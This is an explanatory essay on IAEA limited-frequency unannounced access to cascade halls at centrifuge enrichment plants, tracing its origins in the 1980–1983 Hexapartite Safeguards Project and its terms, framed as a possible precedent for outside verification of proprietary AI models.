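# Limited-frequency unannounced access at gas centrifuge enrichment plants, and whether its bargain suits proprietary AI models

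## What inspectors look for at a centrifuge plant and what operators hide

Gas centrifuge plants enrich uranium for nuclear power reactors. The same machines, run differently, could make material for nuclear weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material is used peacefully, sends inspectors to them. The inspectors most need to see the cascade hall, where the centrifuges run. Operators and their governments most want to keep them out of it, because centrifuge designs are valuable to a competitor and far more valuable to a state that wants a bomb. Limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) is a compromise that lets inspectors enter the cascade halls without warning, but only up to an agreed number of times a year. It came out of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, talks among six governments and two inspectorates that ended in 1983. The compromise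 interests people who want to check proprietary AI models from outside because they now face similar limits on access.

### How a plant enriches uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors burn. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to the 3 to 5% that most power reactors need. The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically because they react almost identically, so operators use their slight difference in mass. They feed uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas when warmed, into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, and two streams leave the machine, one a little richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one a little poorer.

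A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them by pipes into a cascade, in which each stage further enriches the gas it receives from the stage before. The gas that enters the cascade is the feed, the enriched gas that comes out is the product, and the depleted remainder is the tails. The cascade holds very little uranium at any moment, which matters a good deal for inspection. Most of a plant's uranium sits outside the cascade in large steel cylinders, as the IAEA (1985) explained in a booklet on safeguards at fuel-cycle facilities.

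Whatever happens in the hall, the uranium has to add up, and so does the uranium-235:

- feed = product + tails
- feed × its share of uranium-235 = (product × its share) + (tails × their share)

For one tonne of product at 3%, with tails at 0.2%, the two equations give about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium feed and 4.5 tonnes of tails.

They leave out the effort, which the industry measures in separative work units (SWU). Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of course slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, defined the unit as a function of how much uranium the plant processes, what the starting material contains, and how far the plant enriches it. Separative work is proportional to total machine running time, but the definition does not depend on the technology, so the unit applies to any kind of enrichment plant. By the IAEA's 1985 figure, one tonne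 of separative work (1,000 SWU) turns natural uranium into about 0.23 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3%. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year can therefore make roughly 230 tonnes of this fuel material in that time.

Safeguards, the measures by which an inspectorate verifies peaceful use, divide enriched uranium into two categories. Low enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and high enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes HEU as "direct use" material, meaning that a bomb-maker would not have to enrich it further, and LEU as "indirect use" material.

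To judge how much missing uranium is too much, inspectors also use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The table gives the current figures from the glossary and the detection targets that Boyer listed.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal weapon components | Target for detection |
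|---|---|---|---|
| HEU, as a pure compound such as UF6 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| LEU, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The significant quantity is a planning figure, though people often misread it as the least material that makes a bomb. Moore (2025) objected to that reading in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and pointed out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. The figure also drives the cost of inspections. On Moore's account, halving it for plutonium would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money, so any proposal to change the values becomes political. In 1985, the IAEA acknowledged that its detection goals rested on "technico-political judgement and consensus" as well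 as physics.

### Three things to rule out

At a plant that declares it makes only LEU, inspectors have to rule out:

1. production of HEU;
2. production of LEU that the operator does not declare, from feed that the operator does not declare either;
3. removal of declared uranium.

In the IAEA's vocabulary removal is "diversion", and undeclared production at a declared plant is "misuse".

HEU is the gravest of these because it would need so little further work before it could go into a weapon. The commercial plants that the IAEA described in 1985 were meant for enrichment up to 5%, but a centrifuge plant can in principle enrich natural uranium all the way to weapons grade if somebody changes its design or operation. According to Boyer, a centrifuge plant can also switch from LEU to HEU much faster than a plant using gaseous diffusion, the older method, because its equipment holds far less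 gas. Estimates have become more worrying since the 1980s, and the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) warned that some plants might need less time to produce a significant quantity than inspectors had previously assumed.

Undeclared LEU is the plant's normal product at its normal enrichment, and it can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. But a state with a second, secret enrichment plant could use it as feed there, which would take less work than starting from natural uranium. The state could also use declared uranium removed from the first plant. According to Boyer's slides, operators respond to the concern about undeclared LEU by saying that no one would ever produce it.

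Perhaps no one would misuse a plant this way, but the IAEA cannot plan on that basis. Its 1985 booklet compares inspections to airport security, which assumes that any bag might contain something forbidden without suspecting the particular passenger. Inspectors likewise treat each kind of misuse as a hypothesis and look for the anomalies it would leave behind. Most anomalies turn out to be recording or measurement errors, but a report that inspectors found none would offer little assurance if they had never looked.

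### What the cylinders can settle

Removal of declared uranium is the easiest to check, and inspectors can do nearly all of it outside the cascade hall. They use material accountancy, which means checking that the uranium entering, leaving and held in the plant adds up. At least once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, when almost all the uranium outside the cascade is in cylinders and other containers. Inspectors count these, weigh a random selection, check the enrichment with a radiation instrument and send samples of UF6 to a laboratory. They put seals on verified cylinders so that they do not have to measure them again at every visit.

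The instruments are accurate enough for the job. Boyer gave the weighing error as about 1 to 5 kg on a cylinder that may hold several tonnes. Radiation instruments measure enrichment only to within 5 to 25%, which is enough to expose a dummy or a badly short cylinder, while laboratory analysis is accurate to between 0.1 and 0.5%. The yearly product of the 1,000-tonne plant in the example above contains about 6.9 tonnes of uranium-235. A significant quantity of LEU contains 75 kg, a little over 1% of that, so its loss should be visible. The margin shrinks as plants grow, because the same 75 kg becomes a smaller share of the total. Inspectors also count cylinders, which protects against someone taking a whole one. A standard product cylinder holds about 2.5 tons of UF6, roughly two-thirds of it uranium by weight, so a full one at 5% enrichment contains about one significant quantity.

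Undeclared LEU is a different matter, and the reason lies in the bookkeeping. Accountants of nuclear material work with one central number:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last physical inventory plus recorded arrivals minus recorded departures. If operators bring in uranium, enrich it and ship it out without recording it, it never enters the book inventory, and once it has left, it isn't in the physical inventory either. Inspectors would then find that every cylinder they weighed matched its label, and that the difference between the two inventories was the same as it would be if the operators had recorded everything.

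Material accounting is only partly useful for detecting HEU production. If an operator made HEU from declared feed, the uranium-235 in it would have to come out of the declared material, and the IAEA lists a disturbed material balance among the possible signs of HEU production. But the full balance closes only about once a year, while the detection target for HEU is one month, and the balance would not reveal HEU made from undeclared feed. The other signs on the IAEA's list are physical: pipes that differ from the declared arrangement, extra points for putting gas in or taking it out, and radiation that indicates HEU. Several of these are in the cascade hall or at its walls.

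The IAEA's 2019 guide makes the same distinction. Accounting is the primary way to detect the removal of declared material. To detect undeclared production, inspectors rely heavily on checking the plant against the design the state has declared, starting with their first visits during construction. They can't learn much about how several thousand centrifuges were being used three weeks earlier from a cylinder, even though it is good evidence of the uranium inside it.

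A cascade holds little gas, which makes accountancy easier because nearly everything worth weighing is outside the hall. It also makes the hall more worrying, because only a little gas has to change before the plant is producing highly enriched uranium.

### Two kinds of secret

The IAEA wrote in 1985 that the cascade hall contains sensitive information that needs protection "for commercial and non-proliferation reasons". These two reasons would not always call for the same precautions.

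Commercial secrets concern cost and performance. Power companies buy enrichment by the SWU. A seller whose machines produce more separative work, last longer or break down less often can charge less or earn more. A rival that learned these figures would know how low the seller could bid, and perhaps which improvements were worth copying. The harm is financial and falls mostly on the company and its owners.

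Proliferation-sensitive secrets are those that would help another state build its own centrifuges. If they leak, the harm falls on everyone outside the company. Centrifuges also suit a state that wants to hide its enrichment. Boyer noted that a centrifuge plant uses about one-fiftieth of the electricity of a gaseous diffusion plant, gives off less waste heat and takes up less room, all of which make a clandestine plant harder to find. A company can choose to accept the leak of a commercial secret, such as its cost figures, but it has no standing to accept, on behalf of other countries, the risk that a new state acquires nuclear weapons.

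Urenco's experience in the 1970s showed how bad such a leak can be. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany pooled their centrifuge work through this enrichment company under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, which puts the technology under their joint supervision. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the enrichment site at Almelo, and in 1974 he helped to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts, which became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme.

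A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not been properly served with the summons. The network he built around his suppliers went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Until then, according to Boyer, only certain nuclear-weapon states and a few stable states without nuclear weapons had the technology.

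Khan's case shows how much harm a leak of centrifuge technology can do to the world, and that a leak could come through an accepted colleague. It does not show that an inspector could learn anything comparable by walking through a hall. Khan was an insider with years to study the documents, while an inspector makes a short visit escorted by the operator's staff. Still, governments that had just seen someone they trusted leave with the designs were unlikely to be relaxed about admitting inspectors.

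A trained visitor to a centrifuge hall can see how large the machines are, how many there are, how the pipes group them together and what auxiliary equipment the plant uses, sometimes with the maker's name on it. The working parts turn inside a closed casing, so the visitor does not see how the machine works. States already tell the IAEA the nominal capacity of each plant. Anyone who knows that figure can divide it by the number of machines to get the output per machine, which is just what a competitor would like to find out. A maker's name would be more useful to a buyer like Khan than to a competitor.

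A specialist can learn something about the operator's enrichment technology from the layout of the pipework, but inspectors need to see the pipes because a conversion to HEU production might show there. The operator can cover a manufacturer's label without hindering the inspection, but covering the pipes removes much of the reason for entering the hall.

### What the model agreement gives each side

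States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The template for the agreements they sign is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Any argument about cascade halls started from this document, and both sides could find support in it.

Paragraph 5 obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect "commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information" that it learns. Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and if a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, inspectors have to read it on the state's premises instead of taking it to Vienna. Under paragraph 9, the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector, although repeated refusals can go to the agency's Board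 of Governors.

This text names commercial secrets but has no separate category for knowledge that would help another country build centrifuges. Such knowledge has to fall under "other confidential information" or the clause on sensitive designs. This may be partly because the document predates Khan's departure from the Netherlands by more than three years.

Paragraph 76(c) limits routine inspections to the records and to "strategic points", locations that the state and the IAEA have agreed on beforehand and written into a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. If the cascade hall is not on the list, inspectors have no right to enter it on a routine inspection. Paragraph 46(b)(iv) of the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements* also allows the IAEA, at the state's request, to draw a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.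 Inspectors would then measure what enters and leaves that area without examining the inside.

This arrangement is sensible for many industrial processes. It fits the rest of the document, which makes material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance" (paragraph 29) and describes routine inspections as a check on reports, records and the location and quantity of nuclear material (paragraph 72). It fits a centrifuge hall badly, because the doubt there is about what the machines inside the box are doing.

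For a plant handling uranium enriched to no more than 5%, paragraph 83 entitles the state to a week's notice of a routine inspection. An operator who had altered the plant might use that week to restore it, and a 1985 IAEA analysis lists restoration before inspections as one way to conceal HEU production. Paragraph 84 offers a remedy by allowing the IAEA, "as a supplementary measure", to carry out a portion of its routine inspections without advance notification, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The IAEA has to take the plant's operating programme into account and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect announced and unannounced inspections.

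Inspectors therefore had a legal basis for unannounced inspections well before anyone negotiated about centrifuges. But paragraph 84 does not widen the list of places they can visit. An inspector who arrives unannounced under it still has access only to the agreed strategic points, so if the cascade hall is not on the list, he cannot enter it no matter when he arrives.

The number of visits has a ceiling as well. The IAEA's formula in paragraph 80, for plants that handle uranium enriched to no more than 5%, allows a yearly maximum of

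100 + 0.4 × E days of inspection,

where one inspector on site for up to eight hours counts as one day. E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium that means the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The 1,000-tonne plant makes 230,000 kg at 3%, and 230,000 × 0.03² comes to 207. The ceiling is then about 183 days, which agrees with the figure of about 180 that the IAEA gave in 1985 for its example of a plant this size. That has to cover everything: the yearly inventory, the regular checks on cylinders, and any time in the cascade hall. Squaring the enrichment also makes the allowance small for a plant that handles only LEU, on the reasonable ground that LEU is less dangerous. The allowance thus rests on the very declaration that inspectors have come to test.

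Those who wanted inspectors in the hall could also draw on the same text. Under paragraph 6, the IAEA is to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material that could readily be made into weapons. Paragraph 9 requires the state to ensure that inspectors "can effectively discharge their functions". If routine inspections don't provide adequate information, paragraphs 73 and 77 allow special inspections with wider access, but the state has to agree to that access, and a dispute goes to the Board. This procedure is too cumbersome to use whenever an inspector wants to look at piping.

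Urenco's plants had a second inspectorate, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community). Its member states founded it by treaty in 1957, and it runs its own safeguards inspections inside the European Union, as it did in Britain until Britain left.

A state that wanted to keep inspectors out could have extended the special accounting area to cover the whole hall. The IAEA considered that option in 1985 and disliked it. Inspectors who could not enter would need seals and surveillance all around the hall to detect anything crossing the boundary, and the agency expected such a system to be "complex, costly and intrusive". The operator would avoid a few hours of access but accept permanent surveillance of the boundary. The IAEA thought inspectors could best verify the absence of HEU production by having access to the hall, although at the time its inspectors had not entered the hall at any of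 the few centrifuge plants they visited.

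## How six governments came to accept entry to the cascade halls

Soon after the safeguards agreement with the Euratom countries came into force, IAEA inspectors asked to enter Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and were refused. "All hell breaks loose," Demetrius Perricos, who supervised one of the inspectors, said of the refusal in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Nobody had yet settled how inspectors would deal with an enrichment plant.

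Perricos thought that inspectors who stayed outside the cascade halls could give no assurance that the operator wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it further. He overstated the difficulty of detecting diversion, since nearly all of a plant's declared uranium sits in cylinders that inspectors can weigh without entering the hall. But inspectors outside could not rule out further enrichment, and that problem led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP).

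Perricos dated his part in the negotiations to 1985, but the talks were over by then. Menzel (1983), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, the published version of the project's report, dated the project's creation to November 1980, and *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* (1987) gives 4 February 1983 as the day the project ended. Accounts that start in 1979 include the period when the governments were still deciding whether to talk. Perricos also recalled taking over the agreement's implementation after a colleague left, and 1985 fits that job much better.

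When Almelo refused, the IAEA had the broad outlines of an approach to safeguarding enrichment plants but no definitive procedures. Around 1980 it wrote in its *Bulletin* that it had no experience with such plants, because they had only just begun to come under safeguards. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a study of government papers from the period, found that disagreements among states and inspectorates, above all over access to sensitive areas, had held up a standard approach for more than a decade. American researchers had spent part of that decade on instruments to check cylinders and monitor the people, vehicles and packages entering and leaving a plant, using the pilot plants of the three Urenco countries as their model. Such instruments might have kept inspectors out of the hall, but they did not settle the dispute over access.

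The dispute over access was about centrifuges more than enrichment as such. The gaseous diffusion plants were all in states with nuclear weapons, and none was under IAEA safeguards. Brazil was building a plant that used a German process, which separates isotopes in jets of gas, and safeguards specialists expected inspectors to get access to its process area without dispute.

### Eight parties and their suspicions

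The HSP was named for its six governments: the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Australia and the United States. All six were technology holders, meaning they had centrifuge enrichment technology, though Australia had no commercial plant. The IAEA and Euratom also took part, as the two inspectorates.

The Americans had set out their position shortly before in *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, Boright and Brenner, 1980). They wanted first steps towards effective IAEA safeguards at these plants that would not compromise sensitive information. Joerg Menzel went on to lead the US delegation, and John Boright, a State Department official, did much to create the project. The Americans seem to have been sincere about both aims, since the United States was building a large centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and had secrets to protect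 there.

Even so, other governments doubted American motives. J. Christian Kessler, who served on the US delegation in 1982 and 1983 and later wrote an account of the talks, traced much of the doubt to the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. The United States had promoted this large study of the risks of civil nuclear technology, which ran from 1977 to 1980. Some governments wondered whether Washington really wanted an evaluation or wanted to stop states without nuclear weapons from building enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. They had some grounds for asking, because in October 1976 President Ford had declared that reprocessing should not go ahead unless "the world community can effectively overcome the associated risks of proliferation". A country that had just invested in enrichment could easily suppose that the United States would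 oppose enrichment next, and that demands for intrusive inspection were meant to make its plants more trouble than they were worth.

West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about the purpose of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Kessler's account, the dispute was over whether those safeguards should address undeclared material and activities. The answer largely determines whether inspectors have a reason to enter a cascade hall. Inspectors can do most of the work of verifying a state's declarations by checking its material accounts, but finding what the state has left out requires much more.

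As states without nuclear weapons, West Germany and Japan had to accept safeguards under the treaty, whereas the United States and Britain did not. The United States was therefore pressing others to accept an intrusion that it could legally have avoided. Its answer to this was a voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which came into force only in December 1980, a month after the HSP began. Under that agreement, it intended to offer the Portsmouth plant for inspection once the plant was built.

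### Urenco's three governments

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had the further difficulty that none of them could take a position alone, because they ran their centrifuge work jointly and decided together what counted as secret. *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an archive's summary of a letter in a British Foreign Office file, shows the pace of this work a year before the HSP, among partners who already shared the technology. On 19 September 1979 the three governments' Joint Committee assigned some revisions to its Working Group on Security and Classification, which met for two days in October. On 18 December an official at the German research ministry sent the group's report to the committee's chairman, with copies for the British and Dutch members. The working group also objected to a request that the committee had made of Urenco.

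The HSP then required the three to agree on how much an outsider might see. Walker, who worked from documents released by the American, British and German governments, found that the three had great trouble forming a common position during the first year. Their attempts caused considerable tension, and some failed. The Dutch threatened to conclude a "facility attachment" for Almelo, the document that sets out how the IAEA inspects a particular plant, on terms that the other two opposed. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would carry out this threat.

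The prospect of the Dutch admitting inspectors alarmed the British and Germans. The plant was on Dutch soil, but its technology belonged to their joint enterprise, Urenco, so inspectors let in by the Dutch could have seen British and German secrets as well. Their entry would also have made it harder for the British and Germans to argue that terms the Dutch had accepted were impossible at their own plants.

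Walker did not use Dutch government papers. The British and German records are good evidence of what those two governments feared, but weaker evidence of whether the Dutch government meant to settle alone, since a government may threaten to do so mainly to hurry its partners along.

### The American list of April 1981

Meanwhile the HSP had divided its technical work among teams. Team 3 checked the balance of nuclear material, and Team 4 dealt with access to the cascade areas. On 13 April 1981 the Americans gave Team 4 a worked example, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), which went through the possible ways of inspecting the buildings at Portsmouth that would hold the cascades. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues came from three national laboratories and the nuclear division of Union Carbide, which ran the government's enrichment plant at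 Oak Ridge. The US government had already given the other participants a full description of the Portsmouth plant.

They began with what inspection inside these buildings ought to establish:

1. that no HEU could be present;
2. that the declared flows and amounts of LEU were correct and complete;
3. that the design information and the reported operating conditions were correct and complete.

The word "complete" was contentious among these governments. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it, so an inspector who has to confirm completeness must look for undeclared things. West Germany and Japan disputed whether safeguards should do that. The document's stated purpose was to help everyone with a technical task, but one of its premises was the American view of this policy question.

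Next they listed the options. They considered five types of fixed radiation monitor and seven types of portable instrument. The monitors or instruments might go in any of five places: on the cascade floor, in the utility bays at the ends of the building, up in the bays where the overhead cranes ran, on the roof, or at ports in the walls. Fixed monitors allowed three divisions of labour. Inspectors could install and service them; inspectors could install them and leave servicing to the operator; or the operator could do both while inspectors checked from a distance. Portable instruments allowed two, since either the inspectors or the operator's staff could carry them. Each combination might serve to look for HEU or to check the stocks of uranium, which gives:

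- fixed monitors: 5 types × 3 arrangements × 5 places × 2 purposes = 150
- portable instruments: 7 types × 2 arrangements × 5 places × 2 purposes = 140

Gordon and colleagues judged 171 of these 290 combinations irrelevant. A monitor for cascade pipes, for example, is useless on a roof, where there are none. They dismissed another 26 as impracticable and 9 as ineffective. That left 84, of which 77 could serve as a main method of inspection and 7 only as a supplement.

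These numbers are a little less precise than they look, and are most useful for showing what the choices were. A method counted as "relevant" if it bore on the question, whether or not it would work, and Gordon and colleagues warned that nobody had yet shown any of the strategies to be effective. A small group of Union Carbide employees had chosen the instruments after talking to experts at the laboratories, in some cases on very limited experimental evidence.

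To shorten the list, they grouped methods that needed similar access. They treated the utility bays as part of the cascade floor because the bays alone offered only supplementary ways to detect HEU, and an operator who admitted inspectors only there would have needed a long, high wall to hide the cascades. This grouping produced 14 strategies. They then merged similar ones and added some promising combinations, ending with 10, which the table groups by who does the measuring.

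| Arrangement | Strategies | Estimated frequency of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors carry instruments across the cascade floor, or use them from an overhead crane | 2 | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors and also bring portable instruments | 2 | Quarterly |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors on the cascade floor or in the crane bays | 2 | Quarterly to annually |
| The operator installs or uses the instruments, and inspectors check from a distance | 2 | Little or none in normal use |
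| Monitors on the roof or in wall ports | 2 | Little or none in normal use |

Even the strategies in the last two rows might require entry now and then, to confirm that the assumptions behind them still held.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on the instruments they use. Portable instruments measure the hall only while an inspector is in it, so he has to come back often. Fixed monitors keep recording between visits, so he needs to return only to make sure that they still work and that nobody has interfered with them. Gordon and colleagues judged that letting inspectors carry instruments all over the cascade floor offered the best chance of detecting misuse, but also the greatest risk of disclosing important technology.

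They noticed that if inspectors had to enter the hall every few months anyway to check the fixed monitors, those visits could also include measurements with portable instruments. The inspectors would learn more without seeing much more of the technology, because most of the exposure came from letting them in at all. This reasoning favours a few thorough visits over many restricted ones.

They left the number of visits open. For portable instruments, they wrote, it would depend on how likely the parties wanted detection to be and how much weight the parties gave to the deterrent effect of random, short-notice inspections. This comment, near the end of a technical document, contains much of the idea that the HSP eventually adopted.

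### Why the operator could not simply take the readings

Letting the operator take the measurements would have been convenient for everyone. Inspectors would have handed over a sealed instrument, waited outside while plant staff carried it round the hall, and read the results when it came back. No outsider would have seen a centrifuge, and inspectors could have arrived with hardly any notice because the operator would have had nothing to cover before they came.

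Gordon and colleagues considered several ways for the operator to take measurements in the hall while the inspector stayed outside, and rejected most of them. Their main worry was that the inspector would not know what the instrument had measured. They worried less about tampering, because seals, encrypted data and a casing that shows any break-in can protect a portable monitor fairly well, especially when the operator has it only briefly. But to rely on a reading from even a perfect instrument, the inspector has to know that the operator took it in the right place and used the instrument properly. For close measurements on centrifuges and pipes, Gordon and colleagues could find no feasible way to verify both without sending someone in.

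Gordon and colleagues considered having an employee carry a video camera around the hall in an order chosen by the inspector, who would use a clock to check that the time between stops was plausible. They also considered a cart that measured the distance it travelled and read coded markers along its route. They rejected both because the operator would control the camera, the instruments and the recorder, and they could easily imagine how the operator might misrepresent the location or the item measured. They accepted fixed cameras that watched installed monitors or the movements of a crane, because the inspector knows where a fixed camera is and what it should show.

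Fixed radiation monitors raised a similar problem. Inspectors could test an array of wide-area monitors by moving a weak radioactive source along the outside of the building and seeing whether the monitors responded. This test would not work on a monitor aimed at a single pipe, because it detects almost nothing else. Even for the wide-area arrays on the cascade floor, Gordon and colleagues would rely on remote checks only if inspectors had installed the equipment or supervised its installation. If the operator installed it without supervision, they thought, no remote test could establish that the inspectors had a credible system.

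Some operator-made measurements survived. One group used directional radiation detectors, with a device to confirm the detectors' location. Another was made high in the crane bays, where a few fixed cameras could observe the work. But no one, including the inspectorates, had experience relying on equipment that an operator had installed and serviced.

A clean reading reassures other governments only if a plant making HEU would have produced a different one. When the operator decides what the instrument measures, nobody outside can be sure of that. This is a problem even for an honest operator, who cannot show that his readings are genuine.

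Any rule also had to work in six countries. Gordon and colleagues reported that six of the ten strategies depended on features peculiar to Portsmouth, such as its crane bays and roof, and might not apply elsewhere. Some would have required alterations to the buildings, including 8 to 48 ports in the walls of each one. Of the other four strategies, three put inspectors on the cascade floor, and the fourth left the measuring to the operator and depended on unproven locating devices. Team 4 still had to consider approaches with no access, so the list did not settle the matter, but it suggested that a general rule keeping inspectors out of the halls would be hard to find.

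### The settlement of February 1983

The HSP was due to finish in November 1982 but ran over by about three months. It concluded that limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), together with inspection outside the cascade areas, would meet the IAEA's objectives effectively and efficiently while minimizing the risk to sensitive information. Menzel called it the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in states party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both sides made substantial concessions, with operators and their governments allowing outsiders into the halls and the inspectorates agreeing to a limit on how often they could enter.

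*Gamma techniques* reports that the participants also wanted the approach to apply "equally to all technology holders". According to Kessler, all six governments made diplomatic commitments to adopt it for their current and future centrifuge plants, including the United States and Britain, which had nuclear weapons and no treaty obligation to accept it.

Equal treatment of states with and without nuclear weapons probably mattered at least as much as any technical detail. The enrichment companies sold to the same power companies, so a rule that covered only states without nuclear weapons would have opened Dutch, German and Japanese halls while their American competitor kept its own shut. It would also have confirmed what some governments already suspected about American motives. With equal treatment, each government could tell its industry that its rivals were taking the same risk. But this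 addressed only the commercial half of the problem. It did not reduce the risk that an inspector would learn something that could help another country build centrifuges.

The commitment applied less clearly to future plants than Kessler's wording suggests. By 1990 some specialists described the HSP's conclusion as covering plants that existed, were under construction or were firmly planned at the time. They argued that large future plants, with more enrichment capacity and more sensitive information, needed their own full investigation.

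Walker argues that Urenco's three-way partnership both helped and hurt. It is fair to say that it hindered an efficient settlement for Almelo, since the Dutch might have reached one sooner on their own. But he finds the stronger case is that it helped, because the partnership was itself useful against proliferation and, combined with the limited access worked out in the HSP, offered more than a deal made without the partners would have. The delay is well documented, but the benefit is harder to establish because it rests on a comparison with an agreement that never existed and includes the value of joint ownership as well as the value of the rule. Having three governments watch over one technology could be a good safeguard even if their quarrels added nothing to the inspection approach. Still, a Dutch agreement for one plant would not have bound Japan or the United States, and a rule that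 all the technology holders accepted was worth some delay.

The governments disagreed about the purpose of safeguards but still agreed on what inspectors would do. According to Kessler, they reached agreement in stages. They first agreed only to negotiate, and then agreed on specific technical measures, which they accepted even where the approach implied a policy consensus that did not exist. No government had to concede the general argument about undeclared activities to sign.

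The check for HEU may show how this was possible. Under the HSP's conclusion, inspectors in the cascade areas would verify that the uranium in the gas was below 20% enrichment. To an American official, this was a search for undeclared HEU production, while a German or Japanese official could see it as confirming the operator's declaration that the plant made only LEU. They could agree on the measurement while still disagreeing about its purpose. This would have worked much less well for undeclared LEU, where the gas in the pipes looks just as the operator declared and the question is how much of it there is.

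It helped that none of the six governments wanted more countries to acquire centrifuges. In 1984, the year after the HSP ended, the Zangger Committee, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, added specific centrifuge components to its list. Until then the list had named only complete centrifuge assemblies.

The parties had agreed on a procedure without resolving the argument behind it, and someone still had to turn it into arrangements for each plant. According to Kessler, the participants built enough trust early in the HSP for the talks to succeed, but that trust was still fragile and incomplete in the mid-1980s, when the United States and the IAEA began negotiating the facility attachment for Portsmouth.

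## What limited-frequency unannounced access requires

By February 1983 six governments had agreed that inspectors could enter their cascade halls. Inspectors also need to know how often they may come, how long the operator can keep them waiting, and where they may go once inside. The IAEA put the general terms into the internal criteria that its inspectors follow. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) restated them in plainer language in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, for the engineers who design enrichment plants.

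The criteria apply to plants that restrict access to their cascade areas. Inspectors enter those areas unannounced, "at times not predictable to the country", to confirm that nobody is producing unreported HEU. An operator with no secrets there could let inspectors in on every visit, and nobody would need to count the entries.

### Limited frequency

Durst and colleagues put the usual number of entries at 4 to 14 a year but offer no formula for calculating it from a plant's capacity. Other accounts often give 4 to 12. The two sides settle the number of visits and similar details plant by plant in the facility attachment, which can specify where and how often inspectors use each instrument.

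A larger plant generally needs more entries. It has more pipework to check, and a smaller part of it would be enough to make a significant quantity of HEU in a given time. The model agreement's ceiling on inspection days also rises with size, though less than proportionally. For the 1,000-tonne plant in the earlier example, the ceiling was about 183 days a year. A plant with four times the capacity, making the same fuel, would have an E of about 828 effective kilograms, so its ceiling would be

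100 + 0.4 × 828 = about 431 days.

Under the formula, a plant four times as large gets about 2.4 times as many inspection days. Those days have to cover all routine inspection, so the formula doesn't fix the number of entries to the hall, but it limits what the two sides can agree on.

Entries to the hall use little of this allowance. The yearly inventory check at a large plant may take ten inspectors five working days, or 50 inspection days. If two inspectors spent a day on each entry, even 14 entries would take only 28 inspection days. The limit on entries is meant much more to restrict how often outsiders see the hall than to save inspection days.

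The bottom of the range, four entries a year, looks low beside the IAEA's target of detecting HEU production within a month. Twelve evenly spaced entries would put an inspector in the hall once a month, while four would leave about three months between visits. Four can be enough only if much of their effect comes from the operator not knowing when they will happen.

### Unannounced

Inspectors do not tell the operator the date of a visit in advance. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA typically asks to be in the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities.

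The exact start of the two hours matters. If inspectors notify the authorities from the plant gate, the operator learns of the visit when they arrive, but if they notify an office in the capital while still on the road, the operator may hear of it before then. Switzerland has no centrifuge plant, but its *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* has a two-hour rule for unannounced inspections in general. The German text counts the two hours from the announcement of the inspection, whereas an unofficial English translation counts them from the inspectors' arrival.

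The operator can use the interval to find escorts, stop any work that would expose sensitive parts, put loose equipment out of sight, and cover instrument displays that show how the process is running. He should not cover pipes that the inspectors have come to see. In its 2019 design guide, the IAEA accepts curtains and covers only where keeping inspectors away from a location would not adequately protect the secret.

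In a well-designed plant, the operator would need very little of the two hours before letting inspectors in. Durst and colleagues advise designers to lay out the plant so that inspectors who arrive at short notice will not come across sensitive technology. The IAEA similarly recommends keeping the areas inspectors might visit uncluttered and free of portable equipment. An operator who has followed this advice has less excuse for asking inspectors to wait.

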